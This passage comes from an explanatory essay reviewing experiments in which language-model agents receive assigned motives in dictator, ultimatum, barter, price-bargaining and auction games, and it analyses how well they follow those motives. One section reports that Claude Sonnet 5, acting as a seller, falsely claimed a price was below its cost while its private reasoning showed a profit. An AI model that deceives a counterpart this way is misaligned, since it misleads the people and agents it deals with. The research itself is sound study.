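The right response to an offer also depends on the responder's motive. A responder who cares only about equality should reject $2 out of $10, because rejection leaves both players with $0 instead of an $8 to $2 split. A selfless responder should accept even $0 if rejecting it would leave the proposer with nothing too.

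### Motives defined by payoffs

John Horton tested assigned motives with OpenAI's GPT-3 in a 2023 draft. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Its games come from a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player, the dictator, chooses between two fixed divisions of money.

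The total can differ between the two divisions. In an ordinary dictator game the players share $10 whatever the gift, so an agent with the task of maximising the total would have nothing to choose between. One of the Charness-Rabin choices looks like this:

| Option | Other player gets | Dictator gets | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 300 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| Right | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 200 |

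A self-interested dictator should choose Left, which gives them 600 instead of 500. An efficiency-minded dictator should choose Right because the total is larger, and an inequality-averse one should also choose Right because the gap between the players is smaller. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs another game, such as one where Left gives both players 400 and Right has a larger total but divides it unequally. The inequality-averse dictator should take Left and the efficiency-minded one Right.

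Some choices are poor tests of which motive an agent is following. Horton and colleagues introduce the games with a choice between two divisions: 400 for the other player and 600 for the dictator, or 700 for the other player and 300 for the dictator. Both add up to 1,000, so the efficiency-minded dictator has no reason to prefer either. The selfish and fair dictators should both choose the first, so an agent that chose it could be following either motive.

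Horton and colleagues assigned each motive in one sentence, such as "You only care about your own payoff", and had each model play six games 100 times per motive. With no motive assigned, Llama tended to be selfish and the other three models tended to choose the option with the larger total payoff. With a motive assigned, all four mostly chose the option that fit the motive, even when it went against their default.

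There were a few exceptions. In one game, DeepSeek and Llama were told to care only about fairness but didn't choose the more equal division. That division had the smaller total, and Horton and colleagues call choosing it spiteful. None of the people in the original experiment chose it. A leaning towards equal splits can't explain this, because the models chose the less equal division. They may have been reluctant to waste money, or they may have understood "fairness" in its everyday sense, which excludes spite, while the researchers scored it as the smallest gap between payoffs.

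Horton and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiment is almost certainly in the models' training data, and Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that use classic games. The models probably did not simply recall the results, since those given no motive did not choose as the human participants had. But the training data probably also includes a lot about how selfish players behave in such games, and the sentences that assign the motives come close to stating the calculation.

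Because these agents followed their assigned motives, Horton and colleagues could search for the mixture of motives whose combined choices best matched people's. For three of the four models, the best mixture was roughly half selfish and half efficiency-minded agents, with no inequality-averse ones. They then tested the mixtures in two-stage games, where both players make a choice. The average squared difference from human choices was 0.094 for the mixtures and 0.182 for models without a motive. This is indirect evidence that the motives carried over to a different kind of game.

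GPT-4o followed the selfish motive here but not in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. The wording may be one reason. "You only care about your own payoff" specifies which payoffs matter, whereas a description of someone as self-interested leaves the model to work out what such a person would do. The games also differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's partner had just cooperated, while in the dictator game there was no such favour to return.

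*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) tested four motives: equality, self-interest, common interest (maximising the players' joint income) and altruism. All three models tested followed equality and self-interest in every run. They did poorly with common interest and altruism, which the paper classes as uncommon in game theory.

The agent may have failed at common interest because it lacked the ability to add up the two payoffs for each option and compare the sums. The later models in Horton and colleagues' experiment did this well. Bad arithmetic is a poor explanation for the failure with altruism, because the agent only has to find the option that pays the other player more. Default generosity is also a poor explanation, because it should have made altruism easier.

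### Motives described as characters

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) left payoffs out of the roles they assigned so that they could use the same role in different games. They wrote three descriptions for each of four motives. One altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist", and one selfish role was a shrewd businessperson who exploits opportunities for personal profit. A control group received "You are a helpful assistant", a description of a participant in a psychology experiment, or no role.

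The researchers tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They put each role into 90 different prompts, randomly varying features such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun and the labels of the choices. They scored cooperation from 0 to 1 in a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Role | Average cooperation in dictator game | Average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma |
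|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The roles changed behaviour in the expected order in both games. In the dictator game, the selfish and competitive agents came close to the right score for their motives, but at least half of the altruistic agents' runs scored exactly 0.5, while an agent that cared only about its partner should have scored 1.

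The prompt gave the altruistic agents one instruction to be generous and another to earn money. The description of the game, which followed the role, included the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself," and a later line told the agent to make decisions consistent with its role. For the selfish agents, the two instructions agreed. For the altruistic agents, a score of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise between them, so it does not by itself show that GPT-3.5 resists altruism.

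The prisoner's dilemma scores are harder to interpret, because selfish players can have good reasons to cooperate in a repeated game. In each of the six rounds, each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other got nothing. Some partners cooperated in the first round and then copied the agent's previous move. With such a partner, always cooperating earns 6 × 5 = $30 and always defecting earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22, but the best plan is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, which earns $32. Other partners always cooperated or always defected, and always defecting is best against both. The agent didn't know in advance which kind of partner it had, so the selfish role's score of 0.41 doesn't show that the agent departed from its motive.

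The prediction for the altruistic role is clearer, because an unconditional altruist should cooperate whatever its partner does. The two earlier versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with uncooperative partners, while the November 2023 version cooperated at a rate of 0.75 or higher with every kind of partner. Phelps and Russell also note that in Horton's 2023 draft, assigned motives affected only the newer versions of GPT-3. Following a role therefore seems to have depended partly on an ability that improved from one version to the next.

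### Greedy, fair and selfless agents with a veto

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned motives to both players in an ultimatum game. Their prompt defined a greedy person as someone who "only cares about themselves", a fair person as willing to share equally, and a selfless person as willing to give everything to others, then assigned the agent one of these characters.

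The players had up to five rounds to divide $10. After a rejection, the proposer made a new offer, and if the responder rejected all five, both got nothing. The pot didn't shrink between rounds, so the responder could reject the first four offers without any direct cost. This makes it easier for responders to wait for a better offer than in the standard game.

The researchers also varied how the agents reasoned. Some decided directly, and some first reasoned step by step. Others first answered questions about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, about the other player's, or about both. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". The researchers ran 10 games for each combination of nine character pairings, five ways of reasoning and six models, for a total of 2,700 games. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama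 3.1 8B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek R1. Each model played against itself.

To score the agents, Yadav and colleagues set a norm for each character, based loosely on experiments with people.

| Character | Share a proposer should first ask for | Share a responder should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70% or more | 60% or more |
| Fair | 50% | 50% |
| Selfless | 30% or less | 40% or less |

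The deviation score is the distance between the agent's choice and the nearest share that meets the norm. A greedy proposer that first asks for $8 scores 0, and one that asks for $6 scores 1. A low score is good for proposals and accepted offers, but a high score is good for rejected offers because the agent rejected something far from its norm. A fair responder scores 5 for rejecting $0 and 0 for rejecting $5.

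These norms describe how a person of each character might behave, which isn't always the best way to act on the assigned motive. Suppose a greedy responder is offered $2 in the last round. Someone who cares only about themselves should take it, because the alternative is nothing, yet accepting it scores 4. Two greedy players also can't both get the shares their norms set, since 70 per cent and 60 per cent add up to more than the pot. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they set the norms without regard to the other player.

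Every proposer's prompt, including the selfless one's, also contained the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." The agent was supposed to put its character first, but some models struggled with the conflict. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B, playing a selfless proposer, reasoned that it should maximise its share while showing generosity, decided on $5 each, and then proposed to keep $8.

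The agents had to label each move with a strategy, such as proposing fairly or generously. Greedy agents chose a greedy label for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games, fair agents chose the fair label in 848 of 900, and selfless agents chose a generous label in 740 of 899. An earlier version of the paper, published in conference proceedings, reported that greedy proposers came closer to their norm when they departed from greedy strategies. The researchers withdrew that finding in October 2026 because their analysis had included comparisons with combinations that never occurred, such as a greedy agent labelling its opening offer generous. In the corrected results, agents nearly always came closer to the norm when they chose a strategy that fitted their character.

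Greedy and selfless agents divided the money less extremely than their roles implied. On average, their opening offers missed their norms by about 60 cents more than fair agents' offers did. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 per cent of the pot. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to cooperate makes them follow extreme roles only partly.

The opening offers are the better evidence for that explanation, because no responder has yet had a chance to refuse, but there is some doubt about how they were scored. When the researchers widened the fair proposer's norm from exactly 50 per cent to anything between 30 and 70 per cent, fair proposers went from deviating least to deviating most, even though a wider range should be easier to stay within.

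Reasoning about the other player had small effects. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, answering questions about the other player's state of mind brought proposers 16 cents closer to their norms, and not reasoning at all brought them 14 cents closer. Responders' acceptances improved by 25 cents when they answered questions about both players, and worsened by 26 cents when they didn't reason. The researchers then repeated the analysis, allowing for the similarity of games played under identical conditions. Of the eight effects of reasoning that had been statistically significant, only the 16-cent one remained so. The effects of the proposer's assigned character all remained significant.

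The agents' written explanations also don't settle why they departed from their roles. Three of the researchers judged whether the reasoning in 162 examples fitted the assigned character, and their agreement was low (0.26 for proposers and 0.38 for responders, where 1 is complete agreement). Some responders wrote only about the proposer's intentions, not their own character. GPT-4o, as a selfless responder, accepted the entire $10, saying that the rules required it to maximise its share, although the responder's prompt contained no such rule.

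### The same roles in newer models

Yadav and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up on three leading models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on a small, cheap one, GPT-5.4 nano. The proposers were either greedy or selfless, while the responders included all three characters. The agents either made their decisions directly or first answered the questions about both players. With 10 games per condition, only large differences are informative.

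The table gives the total that greedy proposers received over 10 games, out of a possible $100. Where there are two figures, they come from the two ways of reasoning.

| Model | Greedy responder | Fair responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $49–50 | $50–51 | $55–85 |
| GPT-5.2 | $47–48 | $50 | $58–80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | $50 | $89–90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $53–66 | $56–74 | $60–78 |

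Yadav and colleagues interpret the even splits as a failure to propose greedily, but this seems inconsistent with their own scores. In every condition with a greedy proposer, the deviation score for opening offers was zero, so all four models first asked for at least 70 per cent. The even splits were the final outcomes of the bargaining.

Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. As a greedy proposer, it took about $9 from selfless responders in the first round. Greedy and fair responders held out until the fifth round or just before, then accepted $5. The scores for rejected offers imply that Opus had asked for about $7.50 on average before that. Asking for $9, $8, $7 and $6 before settling for $5 in the last round would produce exactly that average.

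Such a concession can be consistent with a greedy motive. If Opus asks for $9 in the last round, it does better on average than with a certain $5 only if the chance of acceptance is above about 56 per cent. A responder who cares only about money should accept the remaining $1, but a fair one might not, and Opus doesn't know which it faces. Opus may still have conceded too much, which would be poor bargaining but wouldn't require any concern for the responder.

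GPT-5.4 nano earned more as a greedy proposer, but largely because its responders conceded. When they made their decisions directly, its fair responders accepted $2.60 on average, departing from their assigned role by accepting less fair splits.

The selfless proposers varied more. When making its decisions directly, Opus ended every game with nothing, whatever the responder's character. Yadav and colleagues describe this as a departure in the opposite direction, because it is more generous than the 30 per cent limit requires. But Opus's behaviour fits their prompt, which defined a selfless person as willing to give everything to others.

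Gemini moved towards an even split when it answered questions about both players. As a selfless proposer facing a greedy responder, it went from keeping nothing to keeping 22 per cent. Against a fair responder, its share rose from 17 to 36 per cent. Its opening offers also became less generous, so the responders' rejections can't fully explain the shift. The cause could be a preference for fairness, or it could be the instruction to maximise its share, which may have had more influence once the agent had to write down its goal.

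GPT-5.4 nano behaved very differently as a selfless proposer. When the agents made their decisions directly, only 30 per cent of its games with fair or greedy responders ended in a deal. The three deals with greedy responders gave the selfless proposers $30 and the responders nothing.

The reported averages suggest that in three of those 10 games, the selfless proposer asked for the whole $10 and the greedy responder agreed at once. In the other seven, the proposer offered most of the money and the responder refused it five times. The average length would then be (3 × 1 + 7 × 5) ÷ 10 = 3.8 rounds. Asking for $10 is $7 away from the selfless norm, so the average deviation of the opening offers would be 3 × 7 ÷ 10 = 2.1. Both figures match the published ones.

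When a greedy agent rejects an offer of most of the money but accepts an offer of none, the most likely explanation is wrong valuation rather than a leaning towards fairness. The model probably confused who would receive which amount. The format of the offers may have contributed, because proposers had to write "I get $X and you get $Y", and the responder had to interpret "you" as itself.

### Do departures run towards fairness?

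Models followed selfish roles well in all the dictator games described here. They had more trouble with generous roles, even though generosity is closer to many models' default. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), for example, found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people do in a dictator game when they were assigned no motive. If default generosity overrode assigned motives, selfish roles should have been the hardest to follow.

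A preference for equal splits fits the evidence somewhat better. It would explain why GPT-3.5's altruists stopped at 0.5 and why the older models' greedy and selfless opening offers were too moderate. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Llama rejected a more equal division when told to care only about fairness, or why GPT-5.4 nano's fair responders accepted so little. The departures don't all go in the same direction, and those towards an even split often have another possible cause, such as a responder who holds out or a second instruction in the prompt.

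That second cause is related to an objection in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) that earlier dictator-game tests used personas and scenarios unlike everyday use of AI, and didn't systematically vary system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The paper proposes running the game under several system prompts, with neutral rewordings of the task, and analysing the language of the models' explanations.

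Phelps and Russell varied the descriptions and the format widely, and the roles kept the same ranking. But they put the role in an ordinary user message, so they didn't test system prompts. Horton and colleagues used only one sentence per motive in the dictator games. In a separate experiment about price rises, they translated and rephrased the prompt, and the assigned political views had similar effects in most versions.

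Yadav and colleagues had another model rewrite the system prompts for GPT-4o's greedy proposers. The proposers' earnings changed by at most $6.20 out of $100 on average, and their deviation scores by at most 0.1. They conclude that the shortfall comes from the model's training. The results make it less likely that the prompts' wording caused the shortfall, at least for that model and role. But the rewritten prompts kept the core task instructions, and the researchers didn't test any model without the training they consider responsible.

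Adding an instruction is different from rewording one, and none of these experiments combines an assigned motive with different standing instructions. A firm might, for example, tell its purchasing agent in the system prompt to be courteous and helpful, and a buyer might then ask it for the lowest possible price. Feng and colleagues describe an auction study in which human judges found that agents matched their assigned identities poorly, and they warn that a persona in the system prompt may not be enough to produce a specific set of preferences.

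Two experiments came close to testing conflicting instructions, though by accident. Phelps and Russell told altruists to earn money for themselves, and Yadav and colleagues told selfless proposers to maximise their share. In both experiments, the rest of the prompt fit the selfish roles but conflicted with the generous ones, so some of the models' apparent difficulty with generosity may come from the prompts.

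## Two agents trading goods with assigned per-unit values

Erdogan and colleagues' trading prompts avoid this kind of conflict because everything in them serves the agent's own gain. They also give the agent a value for each unit of each good, so a researcher can calculate what any offer would be worth to either side.

The game comes from NegotiationArena, an open-source platform for testing how language models negotiate. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) gave one agent 25 units of X and 5 of Y, gave the other 5 of X and 25 of Y, and told both to maximise their total resources. GPT-4 sometimes offered 10 X for 3 Y, explaining that it wanted to diversify its portfolio. The researchers counted total units, so they would score this trade as a loss of seven. But the prompt didn't set the value of Y relative to X, and an agent could reasonably value the scarcer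 good more, so we can't tell whether the offer was a mistake or a legitimate reading of the instructions.

GPT-4 showed a clearer fault in the platform's price game, which did assign values. When the item was worth about ten times more to the buyer than it cost the seller, the buyer countered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41 per cent of games. An ordinary buyer did so in 11 per cent. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 took negotiating to mean meeting in the middle, even when that was worse for it than the offer it already had.

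### Ninety small markets

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten newer models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model played against a copy of itself (self-play).

In each market, agent A holds between two and six units of one good and a single unit of the other, and agent B holds the reverse. Each agent prefers the good that the other holds more of. Some preferences are strong (95 per unit against 5) and some are mild (55 against 45). The two agents' preferences are equally strong in 30 of the 90 markets and differ in strength in the other 60.

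Both agents can see who holds what, and each knows its own values. The researchers vary how much each agent knows about the other's values. Under "least" information it knows nothing about them, under "coarse" information it learns which good the other prefers, and under "full" information it learns the exact values. Each model plays all 90 markets at each information level.

The researchers score the final deal (realised performance, W) and the best offer (candidate quality, Q) as fractions of the largest possible total. W is zero if the agents reach no deal, and Q counts only offers that would have left neither agent worse off. Q − W is the part of the gains that the agents proposed but did not realise.

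When an X passes from A to B in these markets, the total rises by B's value for X minus A's. Because each agent's two values add up to 100, a Y passing the other way raises the total by the same amount. W is therefore the share of the plentiful units that reach the agent who values them more.

For example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 played one market three times. With the least information, they exchanged one X for one Y and realised 50 per cent of the possible gains. With coarse information, they exchanged two for two and realised 100 per cent. With full information, A gave one X for two Y, and they realised 75 per cent. These percentages fit a market with four plentiful units, of which two, four and three changed hands respectively. Suppose each agent values the good it prefers at 70 and the other at 30.

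| Information | Trade | A's gain | B's gain | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 1 X for 1 Y | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Coarse | 2 X for 2 Y | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Full | 1 X for 2 Y | 110 | 10 | 75% |

Of the three deals, the full-information deal is the best for A and the worst for B. A's agent helped bring total gains below the maximum, but it earned more by its own assigned utility than it would have from the deal that maximized total gains.

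### Exact values and harder bargaining

Across all 90 markets, replacing rankings with exact values helped some models and hurt others.

| Model | W with rankings | W with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with rankings, while Grok 4.3 did better with exact values. The reported margins of error cover differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again.

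For Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, providing exact values instead of rankings alone raised both agents' gains, whichever agent had the stronger preference, and improved the quality of their offers. With rankings alone, these agents had often missed trades that would have suited both. That is poor bargaining, and it can be explained without a competing preference.

GPT-6 Sol's agents lost total gains because they competed harder. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer "extractive" if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total, compared with the offer it replaces. In the markets where B had more to gain from extractive counteroffers, the average number per negotiation rose from 0.63 to 1.50 for Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Opus 5.5. These increases are substantial because each agent can make at most three proposals in a negotiation.

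An agent that follows an instruction to maximise its own utility would be expected to make an extractive counteroffer, but the design of the markets also allows for another motive. For example, A might value Y at 95 and X at 5, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45, and each has three units to trade away.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
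| A gives 3 X for 2 Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| A gives 3 X for 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

B has the greater opportunity for extraction here, because each Y it keeps is worth 45 to it and A values Y so highly that it would still gain from receiving only one. But B also gains very little from the full swap. If B rejects that swap and asks for 3 X in return for 2 Y, its counteroffer is extractive but also narrows the gap between the two gains. Both a selfish B and a B that dislikes gaining less than A would therefore make it. The second B would have no reason to object to the full swap until it saw the exact values, because it can't tell from a ranking that A gains nine times as much.

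The averages for Sol fit both accounts. In markets of this type, giving Sol's agents exact values instead of rankings raised B's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the largest possible total and cut A's by 22.5. With rankings, the agents had come close to the full swap, which in these markets gives A about 77 per cent of the total on average and B about 23. So B's harder bargaining lowered the total but, on average, left the two gains closer together.

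Markets where both agents have equally strong preferences better distinguish wanting equal gains from trying to get more than half. In these markets, the full swap produces the largest total gain and splits it equally, which is easy to see from exact values. An agent that wanted equality would propose and accept the full swap. But Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 achieved less of the total gain with exact values than with rankings, so each agent was more likely trying to get more than half.

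The researchers also swapped the strong and mild preferences between A and B, which is close to a reassignment test. With exact values, gains in Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 shifted towards whichever agent had the mild preference and therefore the greater opportunity. The winner changed with the assigned values, even though A always spoke first.

This test could be more demanding, because no assignment makes trading a mistake. The full swap gives the largest total in all 90 markets, so two agents that always swapped everything would score 100 per cent without considering their values. Sol's 97.7 per cent with rankings is therefore weak evidence that either agent was maximising its own gain. A gap between Q and W does not necessarily show that an agent ignored its instructions, either. In the example above, B follows its instructions when it turns down the full swap and gets 3 X for 2 Y, which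 opens a gap of 17 percentage points.

### More goods, more time and a different objective

Swapping everything works much less well with ten goods. The researchers built six ten-good markets in which some transfers lower the total, and ran each one twice with the goods' names exchanged. If both agents hand over everything they have more of, they get only 43 to 72 per cent of the maximum. GPT-5.1 averaged 63.8 per cent with rankings, which swapping everything could produce, and 80.4 per cent with exact values, which is above that range. Exact values raised the total the agents achieved for nine of the ten models and left Sol's almost unchanged.

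Longer conversations can partly replace disclosure. Extending the negotiation from two messages to twelve improved GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with only their own values, but by only 2.8 points when they started with full information. The agents evidently learned useful information about each other by talking. An agent may therefore do poorly in a short negotiation because it knows too little about its counterpart, even if it is working hard for its own side.

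In another experiment, the researchers told a third copy of the model to maximise the two traders' total gain by proposing one trade, which each trader then accepted or rejected privately. They tested four models this way in the 30 markets where B had the greater opportunity for extraction. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. When the same models negotiated directly for their own gain, exact values led to lower totals than rankings did. Exact values thus had opposite effects on total gain depending on the assigned objective, as one would expect if that objective guides behaviour. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the mediator also had a different prompt and no conversation in which to learn from the traders.

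### One item and one price

Erdogan and colleagues also tested bargaining over a single item that costs the seller c and is worth v to the buyer. At any price p between the two, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. The total is always v − c, so the price only determines who gets how much of it. The researchers therefore score a deal with the product of the two gains, which Nash's solution maximises, scaled so that an equal split scores 1:

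W = 4(v − p)(p − c) ÷ (v − c)²

If c is 40 and v is 60, a price of 50 scores 1, a price of 55 scores 0.75 and a price of 41 scores 0.19. No deal scores 0.

Each agent is instructed to maximise its own expected payoff, with no extra reward for agreement, equality or the other side's payoff. This Nash score therefore measures something the agents are not told to pursue. A buyer who pays 41 in the example has done very well under these instructions, even if the Nash score is low.

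The researchers used 15 pairs of costs and values. The seller opened half the games and the buyer opened the other half. Each game had a limit of two, four or six messages, and the last message could only be an acceptance or a rejection. Coarse information here means confirmation that a mutually profitable price exists.

When the agents exchange only two messages, they play an ultimatum game, in which one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses it. When GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's limits, sellers who made the offer took 97.3 per cent of the gains in the deals that closed, and sellers who responded to one took 0.4 per cent. Both sides played almost purely selfishly, whereas GPT-4o often refused the most unequal split in Lu and colleagues' ultimatum game.

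Two other models had results similar to GPT-5.1's under the same conditions. GPT-6 Sol's completed deals had an average Nash score of 0.06, about what a split of 98.5 to 1.5 would produce, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 0.24. With six messages, the averages rose to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Those balanced deals are harder to explain as self-interest. The opener still makes the last possible offer, in the fifth message, and delay does not reduce the value of a deal, so it could hold out and demand almost everything at the end. A steady preference for equality does not explain the deals well either, because the same models took nearly everything in the short game under the same instructions. The openers may have failed to plan for the last offer, or may have expected that a counterpart that had been making its own proposals would refuse a very low offer.

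GPT-5.1 used the deadline more than the balanced outcomes of other models would suggest. When it opened with full information, it reached the fifth message and made a final offer in 17 of 30 games, and in 13 of those it demanded more than before. With coarse information, it made a final offer in only 5 games and raised its demand in 2. Grok 4.7 took the largest share of the gains. With six messages and full information, its sellers still got 98.7 per cent of the gains when they opened.

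Grok's results also show that a score can fall while agents do what they were told. When the researchers gave Grok's agents exact information in the six-message game, its overall Nash score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. But the share of games ending in a deal rose from 80 to 100 per cent. Every additional deal creates gains, and the agents' total assigned utility rose.

### Accepting a loss and refusing a gain

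In this game, Claude Sonnet 5 made the plainer error of trying to accept a deal that was worse for it than no deal. It did this in 13 negotiations, although it had been given its own cost or value each time. Eight of these were among the 90 games with the least information, five were among the 90 with coarse information, and none were among the 90 with full information. A safeguard in the program blocked all 13 acceptances, so those negotiations ended without a deal.

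In two of the 13 cases, Sonnet made a valuation error, wrongly describing the price as profitable in its written reasoning. In the other 11, it concluded in its reasoning that it should reject the offer, but accepted anyway. These 11 include the buyer that valued an item at 41.4 and accepted a price of 55.

The response format may explain the buyer's decision. The prompt asks for the decision first, then the price, the public message, and the reasoning last. A language model writes its answer in order, so an agent that follows this format commits to a decision before it writes out the calculation. In its reasoning, the buyer first calls the surplus positive and then corrects itself. That looks more like a misjudgement noticed too late than a wish to close the deal at any price. The researchers had also asked all models for low reasoning effort, which left less room to work out the answer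 beforehand. Asking for the reasoning first would test this explanation.

Sonnet also made the opposite error, refusing a profitable deal. As a seller with a cost of 22.4, it told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, though it had correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer eventually offered 26. On the last message, the seller could either accept and gain 3.6 or refuse and get nothing. It refused, repeating that the price was below its cost. The false claim had been a bargaining tactic earlier, but it could no longer improve the deal.

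### Auctions that price out good trades

The third setting is a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing the others'. The program matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid is at least as high as its asking price, the pair trades at the midpoint of the two; otherwise, matching stops. Buyers can't bid above their values and sellers can't ask for less than their costs, so nobody can trade at a loss.

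W is again the share of possible total gains that agents achieved, and Q is the share they would have achieved if every profitable matched pair had traded. Q stayed above 99 per cent for every model, whether agents knew only the order of everyone's values and costs (coarse information) or the exact figures (full information), so the prices nearly always matched the right buyers with the right sellers. But many of those pairs then failed to trade. Between coarse and full information, W fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4 to 62.1 for Grok 4.7 and from 98.9 to 91.0 for GPT-5.1, but only from 93.6 to 92.0 for Sonnet 5.

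Suppose (the figures are invented) that a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 80 and the seller asks for 50, they trade at the midpoint, 65, and each gains 25. If they know each other's limits, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask for 80, each hoping for a better price, and they then fail to trade and gain nothing. Full information led sellers to ask for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers to bid further below their values in all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. It did the most harm where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide gap between value and cost, which leaves the most room for both sides to overreach.

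These failures are hard to reconcile with a strong leaning towards equal splits, because a buyer and seller who were given exact values and wanted equal gains could both write down 65. The agents seem to have pursued their own gain and misjudged how the other side would do the same. Such an agent bargains poorly and fails to achieve its assigned objective, but it is still pursuing that objective.

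### Playing against someone else

Self-play can't show how well an agent would serve its owner against a different kind of bargainer. Two copies of an agent that always concedes might reach quick, even deals, but the same agent might lose badly to a stubborn opponent. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of their models with one another, and some of the effects persisted. In trade, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash together realised 9.6 percentage points less with exact values when their preferences differed in strength. But the researchers averaged the results over both role assignments and reported how well each pair did together, not which model did better.

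Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, studied this problem with agents that divide a set of items, each agent having its own values for them. They compared nine language-model variants against fixed rules of thumb and against agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. They then treated the choice of agent as a "meta-game", in which each owner picks a bargaining agent and receives what that agent earns on average against the other owner's pick.

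A small invented example shows what this adds. Two soft agents earn 50 each. A tough agent takes 70 from a soft one and leaves it 30, while two tough agents never agree and earn nothing. If everyone else is soft, an owner should send a tough agent, and if everyone else is tough, a soft one. When a fraction t of the opponents is tough, the expected earnings are

Soft: 50(1 − t) + 30t = 50 − 20t

Tough: 70(1 − t) + 0t = 70 − 70t

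Both agents earn 42 when t is 0.4. This mixture is an equilibrium, because no owner can do better by switching agents. An agent's regret is how much less it earns against that mixture than the best choice would, so a third agent that earned 30 would have a regret of 12. Ranking the agents by self-play would put the soft agent first with 50 and the tough one last with 0, although the two do equally well in the equilibrium.

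Smithline and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were best at combining high total gains with fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. They judged fairness partly by envy-freeness, meaning that neither agent would prefer the other's share, given its own values. The Gemini and Claude models of the time showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called "Tough". These rankings are old, but the method still applies to newer agents.

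Regret measures how well an agent serves its assigned values among realistic opponents, but it doesn't explain why the agent falls short. When the researchers added strategic guidance to the prompts step by step, the agents made fewer blatant mistakes, so at least some of the losses came from not knowing how to bargain. Strategic guidance is unlikely to remove a model's own preferences, unless it also clarified the model's assigned goal.

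In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, including one game about allocating items. More capable agents increased the total gains and took more from weaker counterparts, so when models of unequal capability are paired, an agent's small share may simply reflect a stronger opponent.

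## Three-player chip trading, with humans and an optimising program for comparison

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 216 people, a purpose-built trading program and two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the same game. When a model earns less than its assigned values allow, this comparison helps show how much people would have earned in its place, and how much a program that aims only to earn as much as possible would have earned.

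### The game

Each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, so green chips can serve as money. The value of each other colour is drawn at random for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. The simplest version has only green and red chips, the next adds blue, and the last adds purple. Players can see everyone's chips and all completed trades, but not what the chips are worth to the others.

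The game lasts nine turns, and each player makes a proposal on three of them. A proposal offers a number of chips of one colour for a number of chips of another. The other two players privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a red chip is worth $0.80 to A, $0.30 to B and $0.70 to C, and that A offers 8 green chips for 10 red ones. The trade would change each player's wealth as follows:

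A: 10 × 0.80 − 8 × 0.50 = +$4.00

B, if B accepts: 8 × 0.50 − 10 × 0.30 = +$1.00

C, if C accepts: 8 × 0.50 − 10 × 0.70 = −$3.00

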